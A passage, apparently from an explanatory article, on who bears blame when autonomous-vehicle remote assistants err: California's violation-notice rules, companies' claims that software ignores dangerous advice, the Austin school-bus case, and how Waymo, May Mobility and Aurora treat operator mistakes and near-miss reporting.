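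Accident investigators sometimes ask whether another trained person in the same position would have done better, and surprise tests can help answer that. If 40 per cent of alert, qualified people fail a scenario, the designer is more to blame than the person involved. If 1 per cent fail, and the person involved was watching a film, much more of the blame belongs to that person, though the designer may still be responsible for not providing a fallback.

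Legal responsibility also depends on the arrangement. Supervising drivers remain responsible for the car, even though supervising is the job people do worst. For driverless cars in California, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that police can issue a notice of a traffic violation to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours. According to the State Assembly's paper, the rules specify no penalty for such a notice.

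All seven companies told Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. If so, a remote assistant's wrong answer should never be enough to cause a violation, and if one does, the company can't reasonably put all the blame on the assistant. In Austin, the software accepted the assistant's wrong answer about the school bus.

How a company treats mistakes also affects what it can learn about its failure rate. Waymo immediately decertifies assistants who make mistakes and requires them to retrain before returning to live work. May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into training simulations and coaches the person involved, though it dismisses people for repeated or severe errors. Aurora investigates the causes of errors and promises not to punish staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. Removing someone who has given dangerous advice protects the public that day, but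 an assistant who expects to lose certification has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss nobody else noticed. If they do, the company underestimates how often its operators fail.
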